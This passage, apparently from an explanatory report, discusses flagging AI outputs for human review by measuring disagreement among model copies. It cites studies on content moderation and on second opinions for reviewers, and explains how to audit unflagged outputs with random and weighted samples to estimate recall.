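The argument for the last row is that copies which notice the same things but reach different verdicts probably weigh values differently, so more context won't help. Other rules can override these defaults, for example when the risk is high or the law requires human review.

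The evidence for the distinction is modest. In its first test, on 600 comments, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* by Wawer and Chudziak found no significant difference in human disagreement between the two groups with split verdicts. On a sample of the same size, flags that took account of the form of disagreement identified comments that divided human raters with 40% precision and 85% recall. Flags based only on the amount of disagreement had 35% precision and 92% recall, which may be preferable where missing a comment is worse than flagging one unnecessarily. Random flags would have had 33% precision.

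The later test was more favourable. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 for form and 0.51 for amount. Two other models gave similar results, but the advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions.

These tests measure whether the method predicts disagreement among human raters, not whether it finds wrong moderation decisions, and no professional moderators have tried it. The table also shows that the method would automatically accept verdicts on the 41 comments with similar reasons and matching verdicts, although people disagreed about many of them. This may be a weakness, but the group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

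### Do conflicting answers help reviewers?

There is little evidence on whether people decide better when they see two conflicting answers. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which 1,280 online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more right ones. In the first experiment they also took longer and felt more confident in their correct decisions, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model.

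Lu and colleagues suggest that the second opinions helped so little because they often contradicted recommendations that were right. A flag with low precision creates the same problem. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged answers are wrong. If seeing the conflict leads a reviewer to correct five of the wrong answers but also to change five of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, accuracy stays the same.

In the third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is less certain because participants chose whether to ask.

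A specialist who can consult sources might do better than a worker given two unexplained verdicts on a film review, but specialists also disagree on hard cases. In the word-sense project, all three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 items, so a single reviewer's decision would often have been unreliable.

Agreement between answers can mislead people too. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw several answers to the same question took consistency as a sign of accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking ChatGPT follow-up questions did not make participants more accurate, though some felt more confident after seeing it repeat an answer. Both findings come from small groups, but they suggest that a label such as "both models agree" could discourage people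 from checking for errors that the models share.

Lexicographers in the word-sense project were told to do their own analysis before considering the highlighted senses. As a similar safeguard, reviewers of flagged outputs could reach their own answer before seeing the models' answers, though the project did not test whether this improves decisions.

### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

Reviewers who check only flagged outputs can measure the flag's precision but not its recall. Suppose a system gives 10,000 outputs and reviewers find 150 errors among the 500 that are flagged, a precision of 30%. If 1% of the other 9,500 outputs are wrong, the flag missed 95 errors and its recall is 61%. If 5% are wrong, it missed 475 and its recall is 24%.

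Reviewers can distinguish these situations by checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If they read 300 and find six errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, which implies about 190 missed errors and a recall of 44%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 90 to 410 missed errors, which puts recall between 27% and 63%. Even if reviewers found no errors in the 300, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Reviewers can also find shared errors in the sample, which the flag can't detect.

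A sample that favours suspicious outputs can't be used to estimate an overall rate without adjustment. Möller had another model check 300 web pages to which the audit had given low priority, and it found that 100 might need review. But Möller had deliberately included more pages of the kinds likely to have problems. The model raised a concern on 32 of 75 pages about benefits or legal matters, but on only one of 30 pages with few warning signs. Applying the sample's overall rate to all 37,983 low-priority pages would give about 12,700, but Möller warns against this calculation because the result would have no basis.

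An operator can sample some groups more heavily than others if it then weights each group's results by the group's real size. Metzger ranked all 46,479 translations by an initial risk score that combined source novelty, disagreement and the distance in meaning between the Pali and the English. The models then looked for errors in the 500 highest-ranked translations and in a random sample of 500 from each of five lower bands. After weighting, the top 20% of the ranking contained an estimated 40% of major errors. A reviewer who read only that 20% would never have seen the other 820 or so. Even in the lowest fifth, 1.8% of translations had a major error.

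Auditing a random sample of unflagged outputs takes time that reviewers could have spent on flagged ones. Reviewers should receive both kinds mixed together and without labels, so that they don't read the unflagged ones less carefully. The operator needs to repeat the audit when either model or the type of input changes, because the share of errors the flag misses may change too.
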